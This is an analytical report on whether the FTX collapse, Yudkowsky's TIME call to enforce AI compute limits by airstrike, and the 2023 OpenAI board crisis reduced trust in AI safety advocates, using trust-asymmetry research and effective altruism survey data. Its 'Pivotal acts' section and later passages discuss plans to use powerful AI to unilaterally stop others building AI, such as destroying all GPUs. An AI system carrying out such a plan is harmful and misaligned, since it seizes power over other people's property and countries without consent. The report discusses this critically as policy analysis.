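# What the FTX collapse, the OpenAI board crisis and the call to enforce AI limits by force show about trust in AI safety advocates

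## What were the three episodes, and how could they measure trust?

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, funders, advocates and officials whose main concern is preventing a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Between November 2022 and November 2023, people associated with it went through three public shocks. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become one of the community's largest donors, collapsed in a fraud. A prominent AI safety researcher argued in TIME magazine that governments should cap AI training worldwide and enforce the cap with air strikes if necessary. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days.

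Each event gave outsiders a reason to doubt the people who warn about AI, and each has a date, so we can look at what happened to trust afterwards. Some in the AI safety community have discussed something more drastic, which is using powerful AI to stop everyone else from building it. Nobody has observed how the world would react if it discovered such a plan, and these episodes are some of the little evidence there is.

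### The community and effective altruism

*Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) explains that researchers usually use "AI safety" to mean efforts to stop a very powerful future system from destroying humanity, and put problems like biased software under "AI ethics". This can mislead newcomers, who might expect "AI safety" to cover racist hiring software or faulty self-driving cars. The field was small for most of its history, so one rich donor could make a great difference. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of about $9 million in total spending for 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruist sources for 2019.

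Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It grew in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, and its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. A later strand, longtermism, holds that far more people may live in the future than are alive now. If their lives count as much as ours, preventing human extinction matters more than almost any other good deed, and that includes preventing extinction from advanced AI as well as from pandemics and nuclear war. This argument brought money and graduates into AI safety. Still, many effective altruists work on poverty or animals, and many people who fear advanced AI have never joined the movement. The AI company Anthropic is a borderline case. Scribner notes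 that its early staff and funders had deep EA ties, though neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who lead it, has identified as an effective altruist.

FTX money made the distinction hard to see from outside. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, said he went into finance to give his earnings away, following EA advice known as "earning to give". According to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022), his FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 under a team of prominent effective altruists, gave away over $190 million, and observers expected it to supply up to 40% of the movement's longtermist grants that year. Only about $32 million of this went to AI safety between February and August, by the funding overview's count. The larger link was FTX's investment in Anthropic, which made up $500 million of the more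 than $530 million that FTX and its associates had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to a New York Times count cited in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*.

OpenAI was linked to EA through its board. Open Philanthropy, a large EA-linked foundation now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Two of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement. Three days after the removal, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, presented EA as what FTX and OpenAI had in common, but acknowledged that nobody could yet say how much it had contributed to the trouble at OpenAI. The danger is what researchers call spillover, a loss of trust in people or organisations that had no part in the wrongdoing but seem similar to those that did.

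### The episodes in order

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX was about $8 billion short because it had lent customers' money to Alameda. The rival exchange Binance agreed on 8 November to buy FTX but backed out a day later. On 10 November the Future Fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned in a statement that William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, also signed. It warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many of the grants it had committed. FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and Bankman-Fried stepped down. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

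On 29 March 2023 TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The magazine's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, calls him a founder of the field. An open letter published the same day asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted compute limits, which are legal ceilings on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. The ceilings would fall over the years as training methods grew more efficient. States would track every specialised chip sold, and if a country outside the agreement assembled a large cluster of them, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear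 war. In notes over the next two days, he added that he meant lawful force used by states to enforce a treaty, and that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement did not mention a dispute over safety. The board belonged to a non-profit that governed the whole company, and its independent members held no shares in the company. The four remaining directors were Toner, McCauley, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They made Mira Murati interim chief executive and replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear. Altman returned on 22 November after pressure from staff and investors. Only D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board.

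### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single large action, usually imagined as done with powerful AI, that permanently prevents others from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He argues that a careful laboratory gains little by making its own system safe if a careless one can build a dangerous system a few months later, and he thinks no mild measure would stop the careless one. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, replied that intending such an act is itself harmful, because a laboratory with that plan would frighten its rivals into racing to act first and would have to employ people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders.

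An "exposed unilateral plan" here means a plan for a pivotal act that is made without the consent of governments or the public and becomes known before or after someone tries it.

### What a natural experiment needs

Randomly exposing half the population to a scandal would be the cleanest way to measure its effect on trust, but nobody can do that. Researchers instead look for natural experiments, which are events outside their control that they can treat like the treatment in a trial. Epidemiologists routinely do this when a government changes a policy for its own reasons. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* summarises a framework for such studies issued by the UK's main public funders of health research.

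The event needs a precise date and should come as a surprise. If people see it coming, they change their minds early, and the "before" reading already contains part of the effect. But no one can commission a survey the week before a surprise, so the before reading has to come from a survey that someone was running anyway. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2019) explains how to handle the most favorable case, in which the event happens while a survey is open. People who answered before the event then serve as the control group for people who answered after it. The comparison holds only if the early and late respondents are alike, if the event reached the late ones more or less uniformly, and if nothing else important happened at the same time. The first condition is easy to break, because keen members of a movement may answer its survey in the first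 week and the most disillusioned may never open it, which would make a fall in trust look smaller than it was.

A comparison group that the event did not touch helps to remove whatever would have happened anyway. The usual calculation is difference-in-differences, one of the methods that *Natural experiments for the evaluation of place-based public health interventions* describes:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

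In an invented example, trust in AI safety organisations falls from 6.5 to 5.9 on a ten-point scale among people who had heard about FTX, and from 6.4 to 6.2 among people who had not. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.6 minus 0.2, or 0.4 points. To compare results across surveys with different scales, researchers divide this difference by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the answers, to get an effect size, written d. With a standard deviation of 2 points, d would be 0.2, which by convention counts as small.

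Researchers need to measure trust soon after the event and again months later to see whether it recovered. The asymmetry principle, the claim that trust is easier to destroy than to build, predicts a quick fall and a slow recovery. Without the second measurement, researchers could not distinguish that pattern from a passing shock.

It also matters whether a survey measures trust in advocates or concern about AI risk. Trust is the belief that the people who warn of the risk are honest, competent and fit to be given influence, while concern is the belief that AI itself is dangerous. Someone can think Bankman-Fried is a crook and still fear AI as much as before. Poll questions about AI are mostly about the technology, so they measure concern far better than trust.

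| | FTX collapse | TIME article | OpenAI board crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp date | 2–11 November 2022 | 29 March 2023 | 17–22 November 2023 |
| Surprise | High | Partial: Yudkowsky's pessimism was old news inside the community | High: Altman learned of it minutes before |
| Measure before and after | Best for community members, through EA's recurring survey | Polls about AI, with little on the advocates | Acts of staff and investors, with no earlier reading |
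| Comparison group | People who had not heard of FTX or of its link to EA | People who did not read the article, though readers chose themselves | Staff of other AI companies, who also followed the news |
| Competing event | ChatGPT, 19 days after the bankruptcy filing | The open letter, the same day | The Bankman-Fried verdict, 15 days earlier |

Of the three episodes, the FTX collapse comes closest to a natural experiment, but only for people inside the movement. The TIME article is the weakest, since any change in opinion that spring could equally have come from the open letter or from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier.

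### Whose trust?

An average level of trust across everyone would hide most of the important differences between groups, which knew different things and could respond in different ways. Community members knew some of the people involved. They can lose faith in their leaders while still believing in the cause, and they show it by leaving, giving less or answering surveys negatively. In the week of the FTX bankruptcy, Kahn feared that disillusionment would keep talented students out of the field. The staff and investors of AI companies are fewer, but they can determine whether a safety measure succeeds inside a company. They show their trust by whether they will work for or fund someone who says that caution must come before the product.

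Policymakers rarely answer surveys about whom they trust, so researchers have to infer it from whom they invite, appoint and quote, and from what they put into law. This inference is less certain because those choices have many causes. Among the general public, many people had no prior opinion of AI safety advocates. A scandal may be the first thing they hear about them, in which case it forms their opinion rather than changing it.

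### Limits that all three cases share

This report covers these three episodes because they were famous, and they became famous partly because they did damage. The sample leaves out the community's embarrassments that went unnoticed, so even if trust clearly fell after all three episodes, we could infer little about how much an ordinary mistake damages trust.

The three episodes also shouldn't be counted as independent trials, because they fall within about a year of each other and the effects of the earlier ones overlapped with the later ones. Bankman-Fried's trial lasted from 3 October to 2 November 2023, so a survey taken that autumn as a baseline for the OpenAI crisis would have reached respondents during the FTX coverage. When Roberts called the OpenAI affair "another black eye", he was writing for readers who remembered the first one.

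OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 also makes the effect of FTX's collapse hard to measure. Advanced AI had been a remote subject for most people, but within months they had it on their phones and legislatures were discussing it. The release could have raised concern about AI risk, and with it the standing of those who had long warned of it, while FTX was lowering that standing. Trust might therefore appear unchanged over that winter because a loss and an equal gain cancelled out. Only survey answers from the 19 days between FTX's bankruptcy filing and the release avoid this problem, and they can't show whether trust later recovered.

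The last limit, and the most serious for the question about pivotal acts, is that none of the three episodes involved a secret plan to use AI. Bankman-Fried's secret concerned money. Yudkowsky published his proposal and addressed it to governments. OpenAI's directors acted in secret and without warning, but they used their power under the company's bylaws to change who ran one company. A unilateral plan to use AI, if exposed, would combine the concealment at FTX, the force in Yudkowsky's proposal and the small group of decision-makers at OpenAI, and that group would also control a powerful AI. We can't tell from the three cases whether the resulting damage to trust would be the sum of the damage from each part or much larger.

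## Is trust lost faster than it is won?

The psychologist Paul Slovic made the best-known case that trust is lost faster than it is won, which he called the asymmetry principle. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) wrote that trust can be "destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". He also argued that public fights over risky technology come from distrust of the people who manage the risks, not from ignorance or irrationality, and he thought that modern democracies keep producing this distrust.

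He gave four reasons for this. Bad events are easier to see because an accident or a lie happens on a particular day and makes a story, while few people notice a day on which a nuclear plant runs safely. People also give bad events more weight, and they find bad news more believable than good news. Finally, distrust reinforces itself because people avoid those they distrust, so they rarely see anything that might change their minds, and they interpret what they do see with suspicion. Five years of honest work by an AI safety organisation are as easy to overlook as the plant's safe operation.

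To test whether trust is lost faster than it is won, Slovic and his colleagues gave 103 people 45 invented news items about the managers of a nuclear plant. Some were good (the plant keeps careful records) and some bad (its records are poor). Participants rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust. Slovic originally reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers, so *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) analysed the full data. On a scale from −7 to +7, the average bad item lowered trust by 4.73 and the average good item raised it by 3.07, so bad news had about one and a half times the effect of good news. Falsified records lowered trust the most. The good item with the largest effect was a local board with the authority to close the plant, which gives outsiders power over the managers, whereas a plan for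 a pivotal act would give the planners power over outsiders.

The principle is about how fast trust changes, but this survey measured only how much. Participants guessed, in a single sitting, how invented news would affect their trust. The survey supports the view that a bad event affects trust more than a good one does, but it doesn't show how quickly real trust falls or returns. *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008) found a pattern consistent with the principle among 393 student nurses, but it too used an experimental survey.

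### People who have already made up their minds

Another problem with Slovic's study is that many people already disliked nuclear power. Bad news about a nuclear plant might have moved his participants because it fitted what they already thought. Eiser and White tested this with twelve events, six good and six bad, set in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which their participants viewed more favourably. Bad news again had the larger effect for the nuclear industry, but for drug companies, good news raised trust by more than bad news lowered it. Similarly, in work on food additives, bad news had the larger effect for food colourings and good news had the larger effect for vitamins.

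*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) compared people who trusted an industry with people who didn't, using one survey about nuclear power and one about the food supply. Distrustful people reported less trust after both bad news and good news. In the nuclear survey, they found the bad news more informative than the good, and more informative than trusting people found it. Existing opinions therefore persist despite a good deal of evidence in either direction.

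Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, separated the two explanations in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. Respondents with clear views for or against it interpreted events to suit those views. Among people in the middle, bad news still counted for more than good. This seems to me the most useful result in the literature for judging the AI episodes, since much of the public had no clear view for or against AI safety advocates.

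All of this evidence comes from questionnaires about imagined events, but Chernobyl provides some from a real one. Eiser and two colleagues sent out a survey on nuclear power shortly before the accident in 1986, and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition had risen, both to a plant about 16 kilometres away and to new plants anywhere. But Eiser and White describe the shift as modest, and people's attitudes before the accident were still a good predictor of their attitudes after it. The questions were about the technology, so they measured something closer to concern than to trust in the managers. Still, if one of the worst industrial accidents in history changed opinion only modestly, we should be wary of assuming that a scandal must have transformed it.

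So the audience may matter as much as the event. A committed effective altruist should have discounted some of the news about FTX, a hostile critic should have found it highly informative, and people who had barely heard of the movement should have changed their views most. But people discount news by denying it or treating it as an exception, and both become harder after a jury convicts.

The asymmetry also depends on the kind of news. Eiser and White wrote new items for a small study of 36 people, some describing a single event and others a standing policy. On a scale from −3 to +3, bad events shifted trust by 1.55 and good ones by 0.83, while bad and good policies shifted it almost equally, by 1.68 and 1.69. If that holds up, an organisation trying to recover from a scandal should expect to regain less trust through individual good deeds than through rules that bind its future conduct.

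### Incompetence and dishonesty

People react differently to different kinds of failure. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a filmed job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter mentions that people at the applicant's last firm have accused her of filing an incorrect return. In one version, they say she did not know the tax code well enough, a failure of competence. In the other, they say she understated a client's income on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either apologises and takes responsibility, or denies the charge and blames office politics. A separate group of 71 students rated her just before and just after the accusation. In a second experiment, another 444 students also read a ruling by the state accounting board that found her guilty or innocent.

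The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales, where higher is better. The first two rows come from the group of 71, the next two from the first experiment, and the last two from the second.

| | Willingness to hire her, accused of incompetence | Willingness to hire her, accused of dishonesty | Rating of her integrity, accused of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accusation | 5.28 | 4.84 | 5.11 |
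| Just after it | 3.26 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| After an apology | 4.56 | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| After a denial | 4.22 | 4.45 | 4.39 |
| Apology, then found guilty | 4.21 | 4.07 | 2.63 |
| Denial, then found guilty | 2.85 | 2.82 | 2.72 |

An unproven accusation caused most of the loss of trust. An apology then restored more trust when the accusation was incompetence, and a denial restored more when it was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues attribute this to what people infer from a single act. People expect even competent people to fail sometimes, so they infer little about ability from one failure and can believe a promise to do better. But they expect honest people never to cheat, so they take an apology for cheating as confirmation of dishonesty. Later honest behaviour does little to change that judgment, because dishonest people also behave honestly when it benefits them.

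The last two rows apply to an exposed plan, where the facts are known. After the board found her guilty of deliberate misfiling, students rated her integrity at about 2.7 whether she had confessed or lied, but they were considerably more willing to hire her if she had confessed. It seems that people will keep working with someone whose honesty they doubt, so we can't judge the trust of a company's staff or investors from their actions alone.

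Silence is a poor response to an accusation. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) repeated the interview with 102 graduate students and added a version in which the applicant will neither confirm nor deny the charge because the details are confidential. When the charge was dishonesty, willingness to hire her averaged 3.29 after this refusal, compared with 4.29 after a denial and 3.06 after an apology. When the charge was incompetence, the averages were 3.89 after the refusal, 3.94 after a denial and 4.47 after an apology. Ferrin and colleagues suggest that people believe an accusation as soon as they understand it and need a reason to stop believing it, which silence does not provide. OpenAI's directors did something similar when they gave so few reasons for firing Altman.

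The participants were students judging a stranger on film, minutes after first seeing her. Some evidence suggests that the distinction also applies to organisations. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi, summarising later research on companies, report that violations of integrity reduce trust more than violations of competence do, and that apologies are less effective at restoring it. Advice to companies has often ignored this difference. Fuoli et al. note that crisis communication specialists have generally recommended an apology.

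In both versions of the interview, the applicant had filed an incorrect tax return, and only the motive differed. In many scandals the motive is unclear. Someone who learns that effective altruists took Bankman-Fried's money may conclude that they were careless or that they deliberately ignored warning signs, and the second conclusion should reduce trust in them much more. We should expect much of the argument after a scandal to be about motive.

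### False alarms and cover-ups

AI safety advocates spend much of their time giving warnings, so it matters how people react when a warning turns out to be wrong. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which 64 people read about eight incidents at a nuclear plant. The incidents varied in whether the managers judged the situation dangerous or safe, whether they were right, and whether they told the public. Trust rose by 0.22 points on average when the managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. Whether they had been right made no reliable difference overall, because an open false alarm raised trust, even more than an open warning that proved correct. Trust fell heavily when managers missed a danger and then hid it. It fell far less when they publicly admitted that they had ignored corrosion in a tank, which then leaked toxic material.

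This is encouraging for people who warn in good faith, but Eiser and White tested only one false alarm at a time, and they point out that people believed the boy who cried wolf only at first. They also doubted that the result would extend to a police officer who shoots an innocent suspect. I think a pivotal act is more like the shooting. When managers close a plant needlessly, the neighbours lose an afternoon, but a group that disabled other people's computers over a danger that didn't exist would have done serious harm by force. Real exposures, such as the CIA's use of a vaccination drive as cover for spying or the leaked Climategate emails, are a harder test of all this than invented incidents at a power plant.

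### Spillover

The experiments also give a hint of how distrust spreads. Participants who read about a doctor wrongly judging a situation to be safe lost trust in that doctor and, to a smaller extent, in doctors generally. Eiser and White think this happens because we trust a doctor mainly because of her role, so her mistake reflects on the system that put her in it.

The best measurement outside the laboratory comes from the car industry. In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimated the scandal's effect on the other German carmakers, using difference-in-differences and a model of consumer demand. It found that buyers' valuation of those firms' cars fell by an average of $2,057 per vehicle, and that the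 spillover cut the firms' annual sales by 34.6%. The study also looked at Twitter before and after the scandal for signs of damage to the firms' shared reputation, according to Insurance Journal's *How VW Emissions Scandal Hurt Other German Car Makers’ Reputations and Profits* (2019).

BMW and Mercedes gained some buyers who gave up on Volkswagen, but they lost more from the damage to the reputation they shared with it. In an earlier version of the study, Bachmann and colleagues found that customers leaving Volkswagen offset part of the loss, while a general move away from diesel added to it. The buyers' suspicion was reasonable. Daimler, which made Mercedes cars, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it too had cheated on diesel emissions. People who can't tell who is innocent can sensibly suspect a whole group, even when this is unfair to its innocent members.

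Charities are a closer match for the AI safety community, because both depend on donors and on a reputation for good motives. In February 2018 the British press reported that Oxfam staff had paid for sex in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. In a survey of 1,000 people reported by Sight Magazine, 54% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in charities, down from 60% the previous November. The researchers had expected a larger drop. Nearly all the harm was to aid and development agencies, whose reputations had already suffered from earlier controversies.

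Another survey suggests the same scandal did much more damage. In Charity Times' *Over half of donors feel ‘negatively’ about the charity sector post-Oxfam scandal*, more than 60% of respondents reported negative views of the charity sector after the allegations, and over a third said they were less inclined to give to any charity. More than half said they would not give to Oxfam again, though only 5% had cancelled a regular payment. The two surveys asked different questions, but I put more weight on the first because it compared answers from before and after the news. Asking people whether a scandal has changed their minds invites them to show disapproval by saying yes. The same caution applies to a poll by Give.org, an American charity monitor. Among donors who had cut or stopped their gifts to a charity after a sexual-harassment allegation, nearly 39% said they had also held back a gift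 meant for a similar charity with a better reputation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor Anger at Sexual Harassment Hurts Charities* (2020).

Distrust seems to spread most between organisations that outsiders group under one label, such as "German cars" or "aid agencies", especially where people already had doubts. Rivals gain when the public sees them as an alternative to the guilty organisation. Many AI safety groups were linked to FTX through a shared funder, a different kind of tie that none of these studies measured. That tie should matter most where outsiders suspect that the recipients knew where the money came from, or that the donor chose what they worked on.

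### Three predictions

If the asymmetry principle holds for real events, trust in AI safety advocates should have fallen within days or weeks of each episode, and by more than any good news in that period had raised it. The drop should have been largest among people with no firm opinion beforehand and smaller among committed supporters. A slow decline over a year would count against the principle, as would a drop only among people who were already hostile.

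The loss of trust should also have reached people who did nothing wrong, such as AI safety groups that never took FTX's money and advocates with no connection to OpenAI's board. They should have lost less trust than the people directly involved, and how much they lost should depend on whether outsiders see one movement or several. People the public regards as rivals to effective altruism, such as AI ethics researchers, might have gained trust.

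Finally, trust should return slowly, and more slowly after dishonesty than after bad judgment. Of the three predictions, this one has the weakest evidence. UK Fundraising (2019) published figures from a daily tracker in which public trust in Oxfam fell sharply, then began to rise within weeks. Trust in the people who manage the risks of biotechnology in Britain fell between 1996 and 1999, after a run of bad publicity, but Eurobarometer surveys recorded a sharp rise by 2002. A recovery that begins early may still take years, so the test is whether trust in AI safety advocates was still below its starting level months after news coverage had faded.

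## How much trust did the FTX collapse cost, and among whom?

The FTX collapse lowered effective altruists' opinion of their own community and leaders, and it interrupted years of growth in the movement. It barely changed the general public's opinion of the movement, because most people had never heard of effective altruism. Nobody measured its effect on trust in AI safety advocates specifically, so that has to be inferred from indirect signs.

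### What members reported

The research group Rethink Priorities runs a recurring survey of effective altruists, and its 2022 round was already open when FTX failed. In December the group added questions about the collapse, working with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's main community-building organisation. Of the 3,567 people who completed the survey, 1,012 answered the new questions. Another 300 who had finished earlier answered them through a separate link, for a total of 1,312.

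Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community in December and, from memory, at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points on a ten-point scale, and the median fell from 8 to 7. On questions closer to trust, about 31% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, excluding anyone who had worked at FTX or Alameda, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with the movement.

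Members mostly blamed people and institutions. The crisis left 58% of them with concerns about the organisations that run the community, 55% about its norms and 48% about the leaders of those organisations, but only 25% about its principles. Large majorities still tended to trust Open Philanthropy, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours and CEA, the three organisations in the survey, though CEA was the least trusted of the three.

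These percentages have the same weakness as the charity polls after the Oxfam scandal, since asking people whether a crisis has shaken them encourages them to say yes. The satisfaction figure has a different problem, because respondents gave the "before" score from memory. A year later, Rethink Priorities asked people to recall how satisfied they had been just after the collapse. Those it could match to their earlier answers remembered an average of 6.9 but had given 7.4 at the time, so the remembered score from before the collapse could also be wrong.

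Many people had rated their satisfaction before the collapse, so their ratings did not depend on memory. Later respondents gave lower ratings at every level of engagement, so the decline was not just due to the most engaged members answering first. Adjusted for engagement, satisfaction in 2022 started slightly above its 2020 level and ended below it.

The researchers found no group whose satisfaction fell reliably more than the rest. But the most engaged members worried less than others about the principles and more about the organisations and their leaders, so knowing the people involved doesn't seem to have prevented doubt.

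### The dispute over the size of the fall

Ben West, then CEA's interim managing director, concluded in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) that the crash had not affected sentiment "very much" overall. He based this on surveys of members, students and the public, but acknowledged effects on members' mental health and trust in leaders. Sarah Levin replied under the post that satisfaction scores like these nearly always fall between 7 and 9.5, because anyone who would answer 3 has already left. A half-point change is about a fifth of that range.

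Jamie Elsey of Rethink Priorities then broke the average down. Of the 951 people with both a before and an after score, 43% had become less satisfied, 53% had not changed and 4% had become more satisfied. Two-thirds of those who went down had dropped a single point. To turn this into an effect size, he calculated the "probability of superiority", the share of people who would say they were happier before the collapse if they had to choose. It counts everyone whose score fell and half of those whose score stayed the same:

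42.7% + ½ × 53.2% = 69.3%

If the collapse had made no difference, the result would be 50%. Elsey converted 69.3% to an effect size (d) of about 0.7, which is fairly large.

The more usual calculation divides the 0.54-point fall by the standard deviation of satisfaction scores, which was 1.73 points in the movement's 2024 survey. This gives a smaller result, about 0.3, because it compares the fall with how much members differ from each other. The other result is larger because it reflects how consistently people moved in the same direction. For every member whose satisfaction rose, about ten became less satisfied, most of them only slightly.

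So West's argument about the average was defensible, but the average is a poor measure of trust in leaders. A loss concentrated in 31% of members can do more damage than a slight loss spread over everyone, especially if those members recruit or give money. The angriest members may have left without answering the survey or been especially keen to answer it, and nobody knows which effect was larger. The survey closed on 1 January 2023, before members learned of allegations that some of the movement's leaders had received warnings about Bankman-Fried years earlier.

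### What members did

A pseudonymous forum writer collected the movement's public statistics in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, October 2023) to see whether behaviour had also changed. Most of the statistics began to worsen at about the time of the bankruptcy.

| | Before the collapse | After it |
|---|---|---|
| EA newsletter, average monthly change in subscribers | +289 | −153 |
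| New pledges to give through Giving What We Can | 2022 rate | About 70% lower in 2023 |
| Rise in donors to EA Funds from November to December | 36% (average of five years) | 6% (2022) |
| Logged-in forum users, compared with a year earlier | +143% (October 2022) | No change (August 2023) |

The newsletter is a good one to work through. The simplest estimate assumes that it would have kept growing at its old rate:

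effect = −153 − 289 = −442 subscribers a month

Over the nine months to September 2023, that comes to about 4,000 missing subscribers. But Angelina Li, who maintained the data at CEA, then found that the September total should have been 58,742, not 58,136. Adding back those 606 people reduces the average loss to about 86 a month and the estimated monthly effect to about −375. With the correction, the newsletter had stopped shrinking by the middle of 2023.

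Even the corrected estimate includes effects other than lost trust. A member of 80,000 Hours' outreach staff pointed out that newsletter sign-ups depend on where the newsletter is advertised, and that many come from an introductory web page whose traffic was also falling. Counting the falls in sign-ups and page traffic separately therefore partly counts the same decline twice.

The donor figures account for the usual rise in December. Based on past years, for every 100 donors in November 2022 there should have been 136 in December, but there were 106, a shortfall of 22%. This may partly reflect reduced fundraising rather than lost trust. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, said that its parent charity's board told it to pause its giving-season campaigns as part of the legal response to the crisis. West noted that many other organisations, including CEA, also cut back their outreach.

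Freeman accepted that the damage was real. His daily figures showed new pledges and donors dropping sharply in mid-November 2022. But he thought the 70% figure overstated the damage, partly because 2022 had been an exceptional year, with heavy publicity for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He was more worried that existing donors had become reluctant to recommend pledging to others. This reluctance is probably the clearest behavioural sign of lost trust, because no board had told those donors to keep quiet.

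Falling markets and high inflation could also have reduced giving. AnonymousEAForumAccount replied that both had started well before November 2022, and that neither could explain why people used a discussion forum less. The timing and breadth of the downturn make FTX the most plausible common cause, but they don't show how much of it came from disillusionment with the movement and how much from other effects of FTX's failure, such as the loss of funding and the pause in outreach.

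The figures from 80,000 Hours looked much better. Website visits, podcast listening and applications for advice dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered in the third quarter. The charity had the movement's largest outreach team and had spent little on marketing at the end of 2022, so the dip may have had little to do with FTX. In a comparison of 14 organisations, Li also found that projects for newcomers were still growing by about 30% in 2023, down from 73% the year before. This growth suggests that trust had not collapsed, although public interest in AI after ChatGPT may have brought in some people who would otherwise have stayed away.

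### The lost money and the repayments

The collapse also removed a major funder of AI safety. Within months of opening, the FTX Future Fund had given the field slightly more than another large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave it in all of 2023 (roughly $30 million). The Future Fund's closure would have forced projects to shrink even if everyone had still trusted the people who ran them.

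The bankruptcy estate then asked for charitable donations back. Its lawyers listed more than 1,200 of them and started with the largest. According to the *FTX examiner report*, they collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court, and judged that the smallest grants would cost more to recover than they were worth.

The largest known case inside the movement was Effective Ventures, the legal parent of CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which agreed to repay $26.8 million, the same amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 (Batycka, *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried’s fraud revelation*). After settling, the charity announced that it would turn its projects into separate organisations, which its *EV updates* presented as a way to decentralise the movement.

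The legal danger probably also reduced trust. Michael Plant, a member who commented on West's post, wrote that his trust had suffered because leaders stopped communicating, citing legal reasons, and because he had seen no major changes since. His complaint fits the experiments in which people who refused to comment on an accusation of dishonesty were trusted less than those who denied it. Lawyers may have had good reasons for advising silence, but members could not tell whether leaders were being cautious or hiding something.

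### Why the public hardly noticed

Polls that simply ask people whether they know of effective altruism overstate how many do. YouGov reported in 2023 that 22% of Americans were familiar with it, which Rethink Priorities called very unlikely in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* In its own poll that October, about 16% would have claimed to know the term, but only 3% seemed to have really heard of it, and about 1% passed a stricter test. People often claim to recognise phrases that merely sound familiar. In a later survey, 8% said they had heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase the researchers had made up.

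Real awareness of effective altruism had been about as low in May 2022, so eleven months of FTX coverage had not made the movement much better known. About 99% of those who did know of it did not mention FTX, and their attitudes may have improved slightly after the collapse. But West reported that the few who knew of both effective altruism and FTX rated the movement much lower than others who had heard of it (d of about −1.5).

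The estimated gap is very large. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who knew of both effective altruism and FTX would view the movement less favorably than about 93% of those who knew only of effective altruism. But the estimate is very uncertain, and it compares different people, so it doesn't show that learning about FTX changed anyone's mind. Some of those who knew of both may have already disliked the movement, and others may have first heard of it as the philosophy of a man accused of fraud.

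Later surveys found the same pattern. In a 2024 survey of 4,890 American adults, nine people mentioned FTX when explaining what effective altruism was. All nine viewed the movement negatively, and they were more than half of the people who did. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) surveyed about 5,600 adults the following spring. Among those who passed the stricter awareness test, people who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who had not.

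West originally wrote that 18 of the 233 university students who had encountered effective altruism (7.7%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. After a reader questioned this, he found that only 13 of those 18 had encountered the movement, and he changed the figure to 13 (5.6%). The post still gives the number as 1.1% of all respondents, as it did when the count was 18, and that percentage can't be right for both counts. Even 13 may understate the damage, because the interviewers asked what effective altruism meant and where students had first heard of it, and a student could think worse of the movement because of FTX without mentioning it in either answer.

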